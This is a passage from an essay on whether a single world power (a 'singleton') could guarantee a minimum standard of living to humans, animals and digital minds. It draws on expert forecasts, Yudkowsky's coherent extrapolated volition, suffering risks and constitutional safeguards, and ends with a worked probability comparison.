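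A singleton's founders might exclude anyone who wasn't useful to them from the guaranteed minimum, and a singleton run by humans might exclude all non-humans. Those excluded would depend on somebody inside the system to speak for them. Animals can't organise, and digital minds might have owners who stop them from organising.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how people would treat computer systems that have experiences. For most questions, the experts imagined the world ten years after the first such mind was created, assuming it was a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median forecast was that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist, and that half would want to give them basic protection from harm. The experts expected only limited support for full civil rights.

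Caviola and Saad also asked experts how accurately the typical citizen would judge the total capacity of digital minds to be better or worse off. The median answer was 2 on a scale from 1 (strong underestimate) to 7 (strong overestimate), where 4 is about right. The experts thought people would find it hard to care about minds without bodies, or to grasp very large numbers of them. They also pointed to how humans have treated slaves and farm animals. A few considerations weigh against an underestimate, mainly that people readily see human feelings in anything that talks like a human.

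Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds important. People who think a subject matters usually think everyone else neglects it, so this forecast may be biased. It also covers only one decade, and opinions about who counts morally have often changed a great deal over a century. But a singleton that formed in that decade and fixed its laws could make those early opinions permanent. The experts' median forecast was that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first, so a great deal could already be at stake by then.

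A singleton couldn't solve this simply by asking each mind whether it feels anything. The median expert expected 11.5% of digital minds to systematically and falsely deny having experiences, for example because companies had trained them to avoid the subject.

### Whose wishes should count

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This was meant to avoid building anyone's present opinions into the machine. A machine built in 1800 to follow what most people then wanted might have protected slavery forever, whereas one that followed CEV might have abolished it, because it would have tried to work out what those same people would want after learning and thinking far more.

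Yudkowsky's version of CEV extrapolates only the wishes of humans alive when it is run. Animals and digital minds would matter only as much as those humans would want them to after reflection. He argues that if it would be right to care about animals, better-informed humans would see this, and CEV would then protect animals without counting their wishes directly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes a similar view in *Human Compatible* (2019), saying it would be hard to justify building machines that care more about animals than humans do.

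Critics reply that nobody would accept this reasoning if it left out humans. A company that proposed to extrapolate only the wishes of its own directors could promise that its directors, if they were wiser, would care about everyone else. The promise might be true, but other people would still want their own interests to count, because they would suffer if it were false. Animals have even more reason for doubt, given that humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them after short lives on factory farms.

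An alternative is to count the interests of every sentient being from the start. This protects animals and digital minds even if humans never come to care about them. But digital minds are easy to make. If an owner created a trillion copies that shared his wishes, their wishes would outnumber those of eight billion humans by 125 to one. The designers could prevent this by counting only beings who existed before a certain date, but that would exclude most of the future beings whom the minimum is supposed to protect. They could also give each new mind a claim to the minimum but no vote on anything else, which seems safer for this purpose.

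*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) questions whether reflection would lead people to agree. CEV seems to assume that moral disagreements come from misunderstandings, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. The paper argues that human moralities have no shared core, and that two well-informed people from different cultures could think forever and still disagree.

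Yudkowsky partly anticipated this by proposing that the machine act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge. That is a sensible precaution against imposing one group's values on everyone, but it does nothing for beings whose status remains in dispute. If half of humanity would still deny, even after endless reflection, that digital minds deserve a minimum standard of living, a machine that followed CEV might never provide one.

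### Mistakes made in good faith

A singleton that includes everyone can still be wrong about what is good for them. Suppose its founders must settle twenty moral questions, such as whether a paused mind is being harmed or whether fish feel pain, and have a 95% chance of answering each correctly. If the answers are independent, the founders have about a 36% chance of getting all twenty right. Not every mistake would ruin the future, but the founders can't tell in advance which ones would.

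People eventually correct mistakes like these if they keep arguing about them. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature, and it took more than two thousand years for almost everyone to reject the idea. If an empire of his time had been able to make its laws permanent, later arguments against slavery could not have changed them.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, examines the worst possible outcomes. It defines a "suffering risk" as an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than there has ever been on Earth. A superintelligence might bring this about without being cruel. It might study history by running simulations so detailed that the people in them suffer, or control its own subprograms with signals that work like pain. A civilisation that loved nature might also take wild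 animals to thousands of planets without considering how most of them would live.

But a superintelligence might also be the only agent able to prevent suffering on that scale. It could stop others from running such simulations and relieve suffering in the wild that no human government could reach. Sotala and Gloor conclude that work on making superintelligence safe would often reduce suffering risks too. They also think it may be possible to design safeguards specifically against the worst outcomes, so that a failure would be less terrible.

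That last idea suits a low minimum standard better than a high one. People who disagree about what a good life is, and whose descendants may disagree even more, can still agree that nobody should endure endless agony. A singleton that guaranteed only this would leave many beings poor, but its founders would need to be right about far fewer things.

### Safeguards

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies and regions within it, which would restore some of the checks that neighbouring states place on a bad one. One region might extend the minimum standard to fish, for example, and the others could see whether the results were as ruinous as they had feared. If every region had to let its inhabitants leave, people could move out of badly governed regions, and uploads could move as fast as a data link could transmit them.

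This protects people from regional mistakes but not from the singleton's own, because nobody could move out of its reach and it could close any region that embarrassed it. The singleton would also have to limit how much regions could differ, since a region free to starve its inhabitants would break the guarantee.

Dividing power within a singleton can reduce the risk that corrupt leaders lower the minimum. Suppose five separate bodies must all agree before the minimum can be lowered, and each has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt enough to agree. If they fail independently, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000. But if all five rely on the same AI system, and that system has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that would corrupt them all, the chance rises to about 2%, roughly 2,000 times as high.

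The vetoes also block improvements. If each of the five bodies has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good reform, such as extending the guarantee to a newly discovered kind of mind, the reform fails 41% of the time. It would therefore make sense to require agreement from all five bodies to remove anyone from the guarantee, but from only three to add someone, as long as those three can show how the singleton will provide for the new beings.

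People could agree on a constitution before anyone knows who will hold power. Bostrom notes that a group with a decisive lead in technology might set up a singleton and take most of the resources for itself, whereas a singleton created before anyone has such a lead could share the benefits more equally. Someone with a 10% chance of winning the race has good reason to accept a rule that gives the losers a decent life, because they could be one of the losers, but they no longer have that reason once they have won.

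The winner must then keep the agreement. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and freedom from arbitrary arrest, and within two years Stalin's police had executed several hundred thousand people. A constitution for a singleton would need enforcement that the winner couldn't switch off, such as machines that refuse illegal orders from anyone. The agreement would also protect only those who took part in it or had someone to speak for them, so it would cover minds that don't exist yet only if someone in the negotiations already cared about them.

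The founders could also put off irreversible choices. They could store minds instead of deleting them, settle one star before sending probes to a billion, and set a date for reviewing every law. Waiting even 10,000 years to colonise space would shrink the reachable universe only slightly.

Waiting greatly harms anyone who is suffering in the meantime, so a singleton should provide the minimum at once and delay only what it can't undo. The people in charge during the delay could also use it to make their power permanent. Doing nothing may be risky too. When Caviola and Saad asked experts about banning the creation of digital minds until 2040, opinion was divided, with a slight majority in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that the first digital minds would then arrive in a world with more at stake and no experience of looking after them.

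### Whether a singleton that can be overruled is still one

The strongest of these safeguards would let somebody stop the singleton if it went wrong, which seems to conflict with its power to suppress every threat.

A singleton's leaders can be overruled without ending the singleton if the power to overrule them belongs to the singleton itself. Bostrom allows that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. A court that strikes down a world government's law, or an electorate that dismisses its leaders, is then part of the singleton, which remains supreme. If only an armed colony on Mars could overrule the leaders, there would be no singleton, because there would be two powers at the top.

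Elections and courts protect people only if leaders can't ignore them. Suppose a president controls every weapon and respects the voters out of habit. The voters can overrule her only because she lets them, and a successor could refuse. The safeguard is real only if the forces that put down threats answer to the whole system rather than to any one office. For example, police robots might act only on orders signed by the president, the courts and a majority of regions, and act against any of the three that tried to rule without the others.

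A singleton can't guarantee a minimum standard of living to everyone born in the future if its inhabitants have an absolute right to dissolve it, because competition between states could then begin again. But if it can refuse to dissolve, they are stuck with it even when it has gone wrong. The founders could require a very large majority for dissolution, which would lower both risks without removing either.

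### A worked comparison

The chance that beings will actually have a lasting floor can be split into a part with a singleton and a part without one. Let *e* be the chance that a singleton forms, *b* the chance that it is benevolent if it forms, and *a* the chance that a benevolent singleton is able to keep the floor. Let *m* be the chance of a lasting floor for everyone if no singleton forms, and *s* the chance that a singleton that isn't benevolent is permanent. Then

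*P*(floor kept) = *e* × *b* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *m*

*P*(permanent bad regime) = *e* × (1 − *b*) × *s*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *e* is 50%, *b* is 30%, *a* is 60%, *m* is 2% and *s* is 40%. The chance of a floor is then 10%, with 9 percentage points from the case with a singleton and 1 from the case without one. The chance of a permanent bad regime is 14%.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are.

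| Input | Low and high values | Chance that the floor is kept | Chance of a permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A singleton forms (*e*) | 25% to 75% | 6% to 14% | 7% to 21% |
| It is benevolent (*b*) | 5% to 80% | 2.5% to 25% | 19% to 4% |
| It is able to keep the floor (*a*) | 40% to 80% | 7% to 13% | 14% |
| A floor lasts without a singleton (*m*) | 0% to 10% | 9% to 14% | 14% |
| A bad singleton is permanent (*s*) | 10% to 80% | 10% | 3.5% to 28% |

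Benevolence affects the chance of a guaranteed minimum standard of living far more than any other input does. This is partly because its range is so wide, which is justified because nobody has ever observed a singleton and the arguments about human and machine rulers point in both directions. The chance of a permanent bad regime depends most on *s*, so a safeguard that made bad singletons temporary would be very valuable even if it did not make good ones more likely.

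The range for *m* is narrow because it assumes that Bostrom is roughly right about competition. Someone who expects treaties or strong defences to work might put *m* as high as 50%. The chance of a floor would then be 34%, mostly from worlds without a singleton.

Since a benevolent singleton must care about every covered being, a regime that treats humans very well but ignores digital minds counts as bad. If half of the bad singletons were like this, and they were as capable as the benevolent ones, the chance of a lasting floor for humans would be about 20%, twice the chance of one for all covered beings. Supporting a singleton could therefore be a much better bet for humans than for the other beings it would rule.

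Whether the bet is worth taking also depends on how bad a permanent bad regime would be. Give a lasting floor a value of 1, a permanent bad regime a value of −*x*, and everything else a value of 0. Forming a singleton is then better than not forming one if

*b* × *a* − *x* × (1 − *b*) × *s* > *m*

If a permanent bad regime would be as bad as a lasting minimum standard of living would be good, the singleton needs at least a 42% chance of being benevolent to be worth the risk. If the regime would be ten times as bad, it needs at least an 87% chance. Someone who thinks endless competition would be nearly as bad as tyranny would accept a much lower chance, because they would have less to lose.

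The inputs are also not independent. Suppose a group rushes to create a singleton by force, which raises *e* from 50% to 75% but lowers *b* from 30% to 20%. The chance of a floor falls from 10% to 9.5%, while the chance of a permanent bad regime rises from 14% to 24%.
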